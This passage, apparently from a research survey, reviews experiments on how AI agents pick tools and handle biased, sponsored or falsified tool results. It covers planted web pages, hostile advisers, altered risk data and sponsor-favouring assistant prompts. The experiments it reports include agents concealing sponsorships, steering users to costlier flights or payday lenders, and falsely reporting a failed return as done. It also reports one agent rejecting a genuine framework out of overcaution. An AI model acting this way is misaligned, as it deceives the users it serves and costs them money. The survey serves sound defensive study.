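A tool's listing includes a parameter schema, which specifies the tool's inputs and their names. Li and colleagues, who found the 169 tools named "send_email", tested whether the schema also affects selection. They gave five models from different companies five tasks, such as sending an email or checking the weather, and varied one feature at a time: the server's name, the tool's name, the description, or the schema.

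To separate a feature's effect from that of position, they used a conditional logit model, a standard formula for choices from a list:

chance of picking tool i = exp(β × xᵢ + γᵢ) / sum of exp(β × xⱼ + γⱼ) over every tool j on the list

Here xᵢ is 1 if tool i has one version of the feature and 0 if it has the other. The coefficient β measures how strongly the model prefers the first version, and it is zero if the feature has no effect on the choice. The term γᵢ measures the advantage of tool i's position over the last position.

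For example, some weather tools call their input "location" and others call it "input". For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the coefficient for "location" was 1.78, which means the name multiplied a tool's odds of being picked by about 5.9 (exp(1.78)). If position had no effect, a tool that used "location" would get about 75% of the picks against two competitors that used "input", instead of the 33% expected by chance.

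Schemas had the largest and most consistent effects of the four features. The median size of their coefficients was 3.82, compared with 1.48 for server names, and tool names rarely mattered. Descriptions that explained the inputs also tended to help. These preferences had some basis. When Li and colleagues renamed an email tool's "to" field "recipient_id", models picked the tool in only 1% to 10% of trials, perhaps because the new name suggests an account number instead of an email address. Renaming the field "receiver" lowered the tool's selection rate much less, and adding the same explanation to both tools' fields largely removed the disadvantage of "recipient_id".

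A provider can win calls without deception by describing its tool more clearly. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports that MCP servers with accurate, complete and concise descriptions were up to 260% more likely to be selected than equivalent competitors. A registry that penalised every edit that attracted agents would discourage good documentation.

When the list had only two tools, position usually determined which one a model chose. In a task that involved placing an order, all five models picked the first tool in 92% to 100% of trials when the tools differed only in name. But one of those models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, picked the second tool 79% of the time in Wang's exploratory trials with neutral listings. A model's preference for a position may thus depend on the task or how the experimenter presents it. Being listed first in a registry could help a tool a lot with one agent and hurt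 it with another.

An explicit requirement in the user's request outweighed the order of the tools. Li and colleagues offered models two email tools, one of which could also send a copy to another person. When the request didn't mention a copy, the models mostly picked whichever tool came first. When the request did mention one, all five models picked the tool with the copy field in every valid trial, even if it came second. But when that tool's recipient field was named "recipient_id", three of the models picked it in only 53% to 67% of trials.

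A user or deployer could use this by requiring, for example, a tool that accepts no money from the sellers it recommends. But the models could meet the copy requirement because they could see in the schema which tool had the necessary field. An MCP listing has no field for the provider's income, so an agent would have no reliable way to check whether a tool met the requirement about payments.

### From wording and order to payment

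These experiments vary how tools are described, named and ordered. They involve no payments, and most of the tools are interchangeable by design, so a biased choice between them does no harm. The results support a conclusion about conflicts of interest only if payment leads to the listings and positions that models favour, and if the tools chosen as a result give users worse answers.

Paid ranking could do the first of these. The official MCP registry does not rank tools, but a marketplace that draws on its listings could sell the top position. Wang knew of no tool registry that auctions positions as search engines do. MCPBundles, a directory of MCP tools, sells banner advertisements, but it aims them at human visitors and marks them as paid.

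The fund example gives an idea of what a paid position might cost users. In that example, a paid comparison tool cost the average user $90 a year when the agent always called it. If the agent instead chose at random between that tool and an unpaid one that causes no such loss, the expected loss would be $45. With a 72-point advantage for the first position, the tool listed first gets 86% of the calls and the other gets 14%. Moving the paid tool from second to first would therefore raise the expected loss from about $13 to about $77, with no change to either tool.

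Experiments in simulated online shops provide more direct evidence on paid positions, though the agents chose products instead of tools. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built shops in which exactly one product best met each user's request. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, set to low reasoning, bought that product every time in a neutral shop and 63.3% of the time when the shop displayed sponsored products prominently. In another test, the researchers moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 trials and never bought it. Afterwards, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48, so greater visibility alone can't explain the change.

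When shops used sponsored placement and seven other sales techniques at once, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best product in 51.7% of trials at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort. But in shops with 2,112 products per task, the agent failed in all 50 trials even at high effort, because it never looked beyond the first page of results. In neutral versions of the same shops, it succeeded 90% of the time.

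There is better evidence that a tool's listing can lead to a worse answer. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) set up markets of ten real data tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram, and first ran every tool to learn which questions it could answer. An AI seller, instructed only to get the tool selected more often, wrote each tool's description and revised it over many rounds. The buyers were two current coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which saw only the descriptions.

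Tang and colleagues used five models as sellers, and all five came to write descriptions advertising data that their tools mostly did not return. With four of the models, the exaggeration stayed mild and buyers still got their answers. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied one another until the descriptions no longer distinguished good tools from bad, and buyers chose by list position instead. Their success rate on Amazon questions dropped from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from random choice. On Instagram questions, it dropped from 77% to 40%.

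Nobody told the sellers in Tang and colleagues' experiment to deceive, and a provider that earns a commission on each sale has the same reason as those sellers to want its tool selected. But the researchers held prices equal and measured missing data, which a buyer would notice as soon as it ran the tool, while a biased recommendation would be harder to notice.

A direct test would use comparison tools with known commissions, let their providers bid for positions and write their own listings, and track each request to the product the user ends up with. None of these experiments does that, so the size of the combined effect is unknown.

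## Experiments on what agents do with biased advice and tool results

After an agent calls a paid tool, the effect on the user depends on what the agent does with the answer. A tool may return false data, such as a wrong risk score for a share. An adviser may be hostile, meaning that it knows the best option and argues against it. A paid tool can also bias its answer by selecting or ordering accurate information to suit whoever pays. Researchers have tested false data and hostile advice directly. They have tested list positions, "Sponsored" labels and one-sided selections of documents separately, but no experiment described here uses a tool that earns a commission on its recommendations.

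### Speakers with a motive

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether models give less weight to a speaker who stands to gain. In the first of three experiments, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in an image, then could revise their guess after seeing another player's. Like people, the models moved further towards the other player's number when they had secretly seen that player's own answer than when the player had offered it as advice, and further when the two players shared a reward than when they competed.

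The second experiment extended Oktar and colleagues' credit-card test, which varied the speaker and the bonus, to recommendations in finance, property and medicine. The models judged each recommended option and rated how much they trusted each speaker and how attractive each payment was. Wu and colleagues entered these ratings into the rational vigilance model to calculate how much each recommendation should have swayed the listener. For four large models, the results correlated with their actual judgments at 0.79 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Their judgments correlated even more closely with people's, at 0.92 to 0.94.

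Models that reason at length before answering did worse, with correlations of about 0.7 for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when it was deciding for itself but −0.14 when it was helping a user decide, as an agent does.

In the third experiment, the models read transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed, and rated the product, the channel's trustworthiness and the value of the deal to the channel. The correlations nearly disappeared, but adding a sentence that asked the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives partly restored them.

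| Model | Controlled task | Real sponsorships | Real sponsorships, with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | −0.01 to 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.15 |

The ranges cover different ways of asking the question. The fit was generally better for the shortest quarter of transcripts than for the longest, which suggests that other details distracted the models from the sponsorship.

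A low correlation doesn't prove that the advertisements fooled the models. A model that gave every sponsored product a low rating could also score near zero, because the test measures whether its product ratings rise and fall with its own ratings of trust and payment. A real advertisement also contains information about the product and the speaker's expertise, which the rational model leaves out. The models tested all date from 2024 or early 2025. Still, the controlled task stated the speaker's payment in dollars, which tool results rarely do.

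### An adviser with a hidden aim

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5, and measured what they did instead of how they rated a product. The agents had three kinds of task:

- find a safe download of a video game among real websites, some of which carried viruses (4 tasks)
- choose the best of four listings for the same item, one of them a scam, taken from Facebook Marketplace and Kijiji (10 tasks)
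- choose the one code change out of four that repaired a security hole (10 tasks)

At each step, an outside adviser, played by GPT-5, gave the agent a suggestion. The adviser had the right answer and instructions either to help the agent or to steer it away from the best choice, sometimes towards the worst one. The agent was told that the suggestion came from outside, but not which instructions the adviser had.

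Without advice, the agents succeeded about 71% of the time. Good advice raised this by 19.9 percentage points, to 91%, and bad advice lowered it by 40.6 points, to about 31%. In the shopping task, the closest of the three to a paid recommendation, bad advice lowered success by 46.1 points. Models that did well without advice were not significantly better at resisting bad advice.

In another version of the experiment, the agents rated each suggestion before acting, from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal). Good advice averaged 0.54 and bad advice −0.47. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the agents could recognise harmful advice but followed it out of misplaced trust. This is plausible, but the ratings are averages, so the agents may have misjudged some of the suggestions that misled them. Asking for a rating may also make an agent examine advice more closely than it otherwise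 would.

The adviser was more hostile than a typical paid tool. A fund-comparison tool that always promotes its sponsor's fund will sometimes be right, but this adviser had the correct answer and always argued against it. Results for individual models are also unreliable because there were only 24 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8's 75-point drop in web navigation, for example, comes from four tasks.

### Filtering advice with Bayes' rule

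Robinson and colleagues also built a filter that keeps the adviser's words away from the part of the system that judges them. It sends the model three separate queries:

1. The first reads the advice and extracts only the action it recommends.
2. The second rates that action from −1 to 1 without seeing the advice.
3. The third chooses an action as if there had been no advice.

The filter keeps a running estimate of how far to trust the adviser, which starts at 0.5, and updates it with each rating:

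chance that the adviser means well = trust × (1 + rating) / [trust × (1 + rating) + (1 − trust) × (1 − rating)]

new trust = trust + 0.5 × |rating| × (chance that the adviser means well − trust)

If the adviser's action differs from the agent's choice, the filter takes the advice only when trust exceeds the agent's estimated ability, which the researchers set to its success rate without advice.

Suppose this rate is 0.7 and the agent faces a single choice. Advice with a rating of 0.54, the average for good advice, raises trust only to 0.57, so the filter rejects it. A first suggestion needs a rating of about 0.9 to be accepted. If an adviser's suggestions all rate 0.5, the filter would not accept one until the fourth.

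Robinson and colleagues compared the filter with a simple warning in the system prompt that the advice might be manipulative. The approximate success rates below combine their averages.

| Protection | With bad advice | With good advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning in the prompt | 49% | 76% |
| Bayesian filter | 67% | 74% |

Both success rates with the filter are close to the 71% that agents achieved without advice. By these averages, the filter keeps less than 3 of the 20 percentage points that good advice adds, although Robinson and colleagues say that it keeps the benefit of good advice. It protects agents mostly by making them ignore the adviser. On these figures, the filter is better than no protection only if more than about a third of the advice is bad.

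An agent that calls a tool for information it lacks can't ignore the answer so readily. The filter also bases trust in an adviser on whether the agent itself rates the recommended action well, which helps only if the agent has the facts to judge. If the cheaper fund is missing from the tool's catalogue, the agent may find the expensive one reasonable and trust the tool more. A tool that gives sound advice on most questions and favours a sponsor on a few would also gain trust, and the agent could then follow its biased advice on the questions where the tool earns a commission.

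### Altered data on shares

It is harder for an agent to check a recommendation when the facts it would check against are wrong. *Sell Me This Stock*, a 2026 conference paper, replayed 23-turn conversations about investments with eight models, once with correct tool data and once with altered data. With altered data, 65% to 99% of turns included recommendations that did not suit the user's stated risk tolerance.

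In an earlier version of *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026), which used seven models, the agent looked up prices and news for ten companies in each turn and returned a shortlist of three to five shares. Each share had a risk score from 1 (defensive) to 5 (speculative). The altered tool results included false risk scores and slanted headlines.

The headline percentages exaggerate the effect of the altered data. In the earlier version, unsuitable shares appeared in 65% to 93% of turns with altered data, but also in 46% to 78% of turns with correct data. A turn counted if it included even one unsuitable share, and with only ten companies to choose from, a shortlist of five for a cautious user was almost certain to include one. All seven models also did worse with altered data on a measure that takes into account how unsuitable the shares were, so the alterations did cause harm.

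The agents' use of the false numbers is clearer evidence. When agents cited a risk score, they repeated the altered value 80% of the time, and no agent openly questioned the data. In *AgentDrift*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the reversed scores in about five of 230 turns and used them anyway. Some models also described risky shares in reassuring terms, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 69% of them and Qwen2.5-7B for 14%.

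The usual quality score hardly changed. This score, called normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), rewards a list for placing relevant items near the top:

NDCG = sum of (item's relevance / log₂(item's position + 1)), divided by the highest sum possible

The scoring formula does not include the user's tolerance for risk. If Verizon and Tesla shares were equally relevant, an agent could replace Verizon with Tesla on a cautious retiree's list without changing the score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.744 with correct data and 0.723 with altered data. But when Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues added a penalty for unsuitable shares, the sessions with altered data scored only 51% to 74% as much as those with correct data. A deployer that monitored only the relevance of its agent's recommendations could similarly miss an inherited conflict, because a sponsored fund may be relevant to the request and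 still charge too much.

Asking the agent to check its own work did not help, because it checked against the same altered data. In another test, a frontier model compared the tool's data with its own knowledge and flagged the tampering in 99% to 100% of turns, but its recommendations were no more suitable. *Sell Me This Stock* therefore recommends checking suitability against a source that the agent cannot influence, such as a fund's official filings for its charges.

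A commercial provider that invented risk scores would be committing fraud, and most providers don't need to invent them. One part of the experiment was closer to ordinary marketing because it slanted the headlines but left every number correct. On a scale that measures how much two shortlists differ, the slanted headlines shifted Claude's recommendations by 0.176, compared with 0.384 for all the alterations together. But models that the researchers ran through commercial services, as they did Claude, also differed by 0.174 to 0.230 between repeated sessions with correct data, so the shift may be only ordinary variation.

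### Planted web pages and persuasive labels

Many agents also search the open web, where sellers can publish pages for them to find. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) placed fabricated pages among real search results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each set of pages promoted a particular product or service. How often agents recommended the promoted product approximates a pass-through rate.

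The 13 models recommended the product in 13.4% of cases on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, GPT-5.4-mini did in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash did in 31.4%. Instructions hidden in a page's code almost never worked. The success rate was 14.2% for a single page that posed as an institution, 24.8% for three pages that seemed to agree independently, and 37.2% for three pages that cited one another.

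Adding sources made agents more likely to recommend the product only if the sources looked different. Repeating the same source had no effect, and neither did its position in the results. The agents thus discounted obvious repetition but took different names as evidence that sources were independent. They could make the same mistake with comparison tools that are paid by the same party.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every planted page in this experiment, yet it accepted almost all the false risk scores in *AgentDrift*, possibly because the search results also included genuine pages to compare, whereas the share data in *AgentDrift* came from a single tool. Models may also have learned to trust web pages less than the tools that developers connect to them. Either way, a model that resists misleading web pages may still accept false data from a paid tool.

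Caution also led to errors in a side experiment on software add-ons for agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a genuine agent framework, in eight of ten cases where nobody had planted anything. Two GPT models, by contrast, accepted fabricated add-ons in 17 of 18 cases. Security instructions in the prompt reduced but did not eliminate the influence of planted pages.

Persuasive labels can also sway an agent that has enough information to identify the best option. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, had models choose among products, job applicants and academic papers. In the shopping task, the best product met all of the user's requirements and each of the others missed exactly one. The researchers added a false brand name, a claim of high sales or a "Flash Sale" notice to an inferior product. Models including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o and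 DeepSeek-R1 often chose that product as a result.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues kept the difference in quality small because a strong model would detect a large one and ignore the label. If that is right, paid labels will sway agents mostly between products of similar quality, where each user loses little. The two funds in the earlier example differ sixfold in price, so an agent given both charges should be hard to sway. But a seller could still profit from many small distortions, and a large difference doesn't protect users if the tool omits it.

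### Accurate results in a paid order

These experiments all involve false claims. The best evidence on ordinary advertising comes from *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, discussed earlier, in which Allouah and four co-authors randomly assigned positions and tags to eight products in a mock shop. A "Sponsored" tag made agents less likely to choose a product, but a place in the top row more than offset that effect.

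The table shows the estimated purchase share after each change for a product that an agent would otherwise buy 10% of the time. The first and last rows are the researchers' estimates from October 2025. The middle row is a calculation from their coefficients.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag added | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Tag added, and product moved from the bottom row to the top | about 25% | about 20% | about 11% |
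| "Overall Pick" badge added | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller that moved to the top row could roughly double its price without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it could raise its price by about 17%.

The "Overall Pick" badge is a recommendation from the shop, and the agents treated it as reliable. Its effect suggests that a provider could sell influence over agents' choices by awarding a "top pick" badge to whoever paid and not disclosing the payment.

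Position and badges still affected the agents' choices when the agents received a plain ranked list of data, as they would from a tool, instead of a web page. Telling an agent to ignore position made little difference. Telling it also to prioritise price reduced the badge's effect, but position still had some effect, so re-sorting the list is a safer remedy.

Affonso points out that a platform could exploit this weakness without knowing about it. If sellers bid for positions, the highest bidders get the places that agents favour, and the platform sees only that its revenue has risen. The same paper cites an experiment, Magentic Marketplace, in which shopping agents favoured the first offer they received so strongly that speed gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage that quality did.

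Allouah and co-authors assigned the tags at random, so a tag carried no information about which seller had paid or why. The agents also saw all eight products. In the CAVEAT shops described earlier, moving an inferior product into a sponsored slot was equivalent to a pass-through rate of 80%, though this result comes from one product in one test.

A paid catalogue can also mislead by leaving things out. The closest test of this is *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026), which gave agents one-sided sets of documents about remote work, each unremarkable on its own. Usman compared an agent's decisions after reading five documents that leaned one way with its decisions after five that leaned the other way. The difference predicted how the agent would respond to 45 new documents, with a rank correlation of 0.855 across three families of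 open models.

In one susceptible model, Usman confirmed that the choice of documents caused the shift, because reordering the same documents did not cause one. A warning about where the documents came from did not reliably help. But three versions of OpenAI's Codex agent showed no statistically significant shift with the full set of documents, so the problem may be smaller in some deployed agents. The documents concerned a single invented setting and nobody was selling anything, but the method would suit paid tools. For example, a deployer could give its agent small, deliberately one-sided sets of funds and see how easily its recommendations change.

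### Reporting the influence to the user

A user can correct for a sponsor's influence only if the agent mentions it. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents report honestly on what they have done. The agents carried out everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or organising email, in simulated apps. The test covered 477 combinations of task and pressure, and in 47 of them the pressure was a sponsorship that favoured particular options. Other pressures included orders from a person in authority, corrupted files and limits on how many searches the agent could make.

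Another model compared each agent's report with the record of its actions. It looked for false claims, omissions of important facts that the agent knew, and evasive wording about known problems. Across all kinds of pressure, it judged 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs deceptive, 15.0% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's and none of Claude Opus 5's.

These rates provide little evidence about sponsorship in particular, which accounted for a tenth of the cases. They also measure what agents reported rather than what they chose, so an agent that bought the sponsored product and openly said why would count as honest. In one sponsorship case, GLM 5.3 FlashX was asked to return an Amazon purchase and rejected an instruction that favoured a sponsor. It then invented reference numbers for the return and reported success, although the return had failed. An experiment on inherited conflicts would therefore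 need to record the agent's choice and its explanation separately.

### Training for loyalty

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, tried to train resistance into the model itself rather than add warnings or filters to a finished model. They define loyalty as control over the information an agent gives out and takes in. The agent should not reveal facts that the other side could use against the user. It should also not let outside material displace the evidence that the user has authorised, a failure they call "manipulative information uptake".

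Both failures matter when an agent uses a paid tool. In a simulated rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 revealed the user's budget and lease requirements. An agent could also reveal a user's budget in a request to a comparison service. The Indian insurance salespeople discussed earlier seem to have based their proposals on what the customer could afford. When GPT-5.5 gave financial advice, fake endorsements and urgent wording changed its recommendations even though it knew that the user needed ready access to the money.

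Huang and colleagues built LoyalAgent-Bench, a benchmark of 10,298 examples. For the examples about manipulation, they establish the best decision using only clean evidence, then add manipulative material and test whether the agent still makes that decision. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 if its reasons rest fully on clean evidence and 0.5 if they have no such support. A wrong answer gets between −1 and −0.5. For the examples about leaks, another model tries to reconstruct the user's private facts from the agent's reply, and the more it recovers, the lower the reward. During training, the agent writes several answers to each prompt and becomes more likely to produce answers that score above the group's average.

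Training small open models this way made their decisions up to 29 percentage points more accurate and raised the share of their stated reasons that rested on clean evidence by up to 49 points. Progress on the user's task improved by up to 11 points, and leaks per reply fell by 31 to 44 points in models with 8 billion parameters. A smaller model did no worse on tests of mathematics and narrative reasoning after training. The test examples came from the same process as the training examples, so performance against a seller with new tactics could be lower.

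The definition also fits inherited conflicts imperfectly. The manipulative material in the benchmark contains no useful information, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring it, whereas a paid recommendation usually contains some, as in the earlier fund example. If a deployer has told its agent to use a particular comparison tool, the tool's results would also seem to count as authorised evidence, so the agent could follow a paid ranking and still be loyal by this definition. Training agents to handle inherited conflicts would require examples in which authorised sources have a financial interest, and rewards for giving those sources partial weight.

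### Chains with more than one handoff

In most of these experiments, the biased material goes directly to the agent that makes the recommendation. A commercial chain may be longer, for example when a user's agent hires a travel agent program that consults a paid hotel search. Two studies from late 2026 follow a bias through several agents, but neither involves payment from a seller.

*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) gave agents a coordinated selection of genuine comments from Threads, a social network, and had them pass their conclusions down a chain. The comments shifted the judgment of the agent that read them, and comments of the opposite kind shifted it the other way. When later agents did not see the comments, the shift shrank by 54% over two handoffs. If both handoffs weakened it equally, each agent passed on about two thirds of the shift it received.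 More of the shift survived when every agent saw the comments.

A longer chain may therefore dilute a bias, provided that each agent forms its own view and the biased source reaches only one of them. The effect also depended on which model read the biased source, since some models were four times as susceptible as others. A deployer could use its most resistant model to read outside material and give the remaining work to cheaper models.

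*Corrupting Ties* (2026) injected biased statements into networks of agents connected in different ways. In a chain of Qwen3-8B agents, the bias generally weakened with distance, but not evenly. Biasing the first agent produced about 25% divergence in the second agent's decisions, while biasing the second produced 32% in the third's. Results from a ring of agents suggested that an agent might resist explicit bias from its neighbour but accept the same bias after other agents had paraphrased it. If so, an agent that rewrites a tool's sales talk in neutral language could make the bias harder for the next agent to detect.

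Bias spread less in networks where every agent could receive input from many others. A network with a single central agent was much more vulnerable, because bias in that agent reached all the others and persisted in its own later decisions. A comparison tool that many agents consult is in a similar position, although it doesn't receive input from them.

In the experiment with Threads comments, the agents almost never restated the claims that had influenced them, so reading their messages would not have revealed the problem. To trace an inherited bias through such a chain, a deployer would have to record what each agent read as well as what it wrote.

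## Experiments on models told to favour sponsors, and on the people they advise

In the experiments so far, the biased source was a data feed, a set of web pages or a hostile adviser. In commercial use, it could be another company's advice agent. For example, a travel site might run a chat assistant whose system prompt names certain airlines as sponsors. A user's personal agent that calls this assistant as a tool inherits the site's conflict of interest but receives only the assistant's reply, not its instructions.

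Researchers have measured how often models acting as assistants recommend a sponsor's product over a better one, and how readily people follow such advice.

### The flight-booking test

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as the assistant on a flight-booking site. A user wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model could recommend one of two flights with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $699. The researchers chose the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so a model's bias towards a particular airline can't explain the results.

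The system prompt suggested favouring sponsors but did not order it. One version asked the model to prioritise showing sponsors' flights, another said to "try to guide customers towards purchasing" them, and a third said company guidelines recommended favouring them. Which wording was used made no significant difference. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of user.

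Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. The table gives the averages for five of the leading models. The last column, from a second experiment described below, shows how often a model didn't disclose the sponsorship when it mentioned a sponsored flight.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Did not disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
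| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% |

At the midpoints of the two price ranges, the sponsored flight costs $750 more. A user who always followed an assistant like GPT-5.1 would therefore overpay by about $375 per trip on average. If a personal agent with a pass-through rate of 0.8 stood between them, the average overpayment would be about $300. An agent that could see both fares should reduce it much further, but an assistant may mention only the flight it recommends.

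Models recommended the sponsored flight to users who seemed wealthy in 64.1% of trials, compared with 48.6% for users who seemed poorer. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 points for Claude 4.5 Opus. The paper gives Gemini 3 Pro's rate for poorer users as 27% in one place and 0% in another. Reasoning before answering widened the gap. It raised the rate for wealthy users by 17.5 points and lowered it for poorer users by 9, although the decrease was not statistically significant across all models.

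The wealthy users in the profiles were surgeons, lawyers and executives, mostly flying to see friends, attend a concert or take a holiday. The poorer users worked in warehouses or fast food and had a family or work emergency. Some of the gap could therefore come from the purpose of the trip rather than wealth. A follow-up that stated the user's funds in dollars gives better evidence of the effect of wealth.

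### How the models weighed the user against the company

In that follow-up, Wu and colleagues gave the model the user's wealth, from $400 to $200,000, and the site's commission, which was 1%, 10% or 20% of the fare. They then described each model's choices with a formula. The user's benefit from a flight is the value of the trip minus the price as a fraction of the user's wealth. The company's benefit is its basic profit plus its commission. The model weighs the two:

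value of recommending a flight = β × user's benefit + γ × company's benefit

Both flights get the user to Mumbai, and the formula assumes that the basic profit is the same on each, so only the prices and the commission affect the choice:

chance of recommending the sponsored flight = σ(α + β × (cheaper fare − sponsored fare) / wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored fare)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. α is the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, apart from either side's gains. β measures how much the cost to the user lowers the probability of that recommendation, and γ measures how much a larger commission raises it.

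If a sponsored fare is $1,350 and the alternative is $600, the extra cost enters the formula as −0.75 for a user with $1,000 and −0.0075 for a user with $100,000. A 10% commission on the sponsored fare is $135 in both cases. Because these quantities are on different scales, the researchers divided each by its standard deviation, a measure of its typical variation, before estimating β and γ.

With reasoning, GPT-5.1's odds of recommending the sponsored flight fell by more than half when the cost to the user rose by one standard deviation (β = 0.81), and rose by about 40% when the commission increased by one standard deviation (γ = 0.35). Gemini 3 Pro was far more sensitive to the user's cost (β = 2.57) and barely responded to the commission (γ = 0.01). Most models responded to the user's cost, but fewer responded consistently to the commission.

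These estimates are rough because the formula explains only a modest part of most models' choices. Where a model nearly always picks the sponsored flight, there is too little variation to estimate anything, as with Grok-3 without reasoning, for which γ came out at 229. The formula also makes the moral assumption that overcharging a rich customer hardly matters, so a model with a high β protects poor users but may still send rich ones to a flight that costs twice as much for no benefit.

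*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test on GPT-3.5. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the share of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by 78 to 80 points. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, by contrast, brokers' bias grows with the difference between commissions. Being named as a sponsor mattered to GPT-3.5's recommendations, but the size of the payment had little effect, so a seller could get most of the benefit for a small fee.

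Some models recommended flights that the user couldn't afford. When the user could afford only the cheaper flight, models recommended the sponsored one in 21.4% of trials on average. When the user could afford neither, the share rose to 31.5%.

### Asking the assistant to put the customer first

A deployer could try to limit the bias by instructing the model to act only in the customer's interests. When Wu and colleagues tested this, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, though few stopped entirely. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended reasoning recommended it less often whichever side the instruction favoured. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often under almost every version of the instruction, and their rates often passed 90%, even when the prompt told them to serve only the customer. The researchers don't explain why. When Maier and colleagues gave GPT-4o the customer-first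 instruction, its rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 45% to 26%.

The site might not notice that its assistant was harming customers, because companies often compare two versions of an assistant by counting bookings. *TourMart* (2026), which proposes an audit for AI travel agents, points out that this count can be the same whether a message steers the traveller to a better match or to a worse one that pays more commission.

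A personal agent can choose how to phrase its request, even though it can't edit another company's system prompt. Maier and colleagues added one short sentence to the user's message in the flight test and measured how often models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Gist of the added sentence | Ten open models | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
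| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The most successful sentence asked for a table but also told the model to pick the cheapest flight, so the table may not explain its success, despite the paper's title. On the open models, the same rule worked nearly as well without a table. The rule suits a choice between two similar flights but not one between insurance policies, where the cheapest may cover the least. It also works only if the assistant has information about the cheaper flight, as it always did here. Still, a personal agent could easily add such a sentence to every request, and a precise criterion clearly works better than asking for independence.

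### Offers nobody asked for

In the second experiment, the user asked the assistant to book a flight they had already chosen, on an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative in at least some trials. Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the user and on whether it reasoned first.

Wu and colleagues found bias in the models' tone and omissions, but no false statements about prices, durations or stops. When Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned the far more expensive sponsored flight, it described that flight more favourably than the requested one about 95% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did so. Across all models, replies that mentioned a sponsored flight left out its price 21% of the time and its sponsorship 65% of the time.

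The 65% average covers only replies that mentioned a sponsored flight, and it counts silence about the sponsorship as concealment. The prompt neither required nor forbade disclosure, so the average is not evidence that the models intended to hide anything. But a personal agent that doesn't know about a payment has no reason to discount the recommendation, as it could in the earlier example with Bayes' rule if it knew. Of the five models in the first table, Claude 4.5 Opus promoted sponsors least and disclosed them least. A personal agent that called an assistant built on it would get biased advice less often but would find it harder to recognise.

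Wu and colleagues also tested sponsors outside the travel industry. In one test, the assistant helped with a mathematics problem while its prompt named paid study services as sponsors and asked it to promote them when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. All the models tried to solve the problem themselves, but many also advertised the services. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in 25% of replies and Grok 4.1 Fast in 47%, while GPT-5.1 never did.

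In the other test, the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, and the users needed money for rent, a car repair or a brother's insulin. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders in at most 1% of replies, while every other model shown in the results did so in at least 60%. GPT-5.1 could ignore a needless sponsor and still promote a harmful one, so a deployer can't infer how a model will treat one kind of sponsor from how it treats another.

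### What a second team found, and which models have changed

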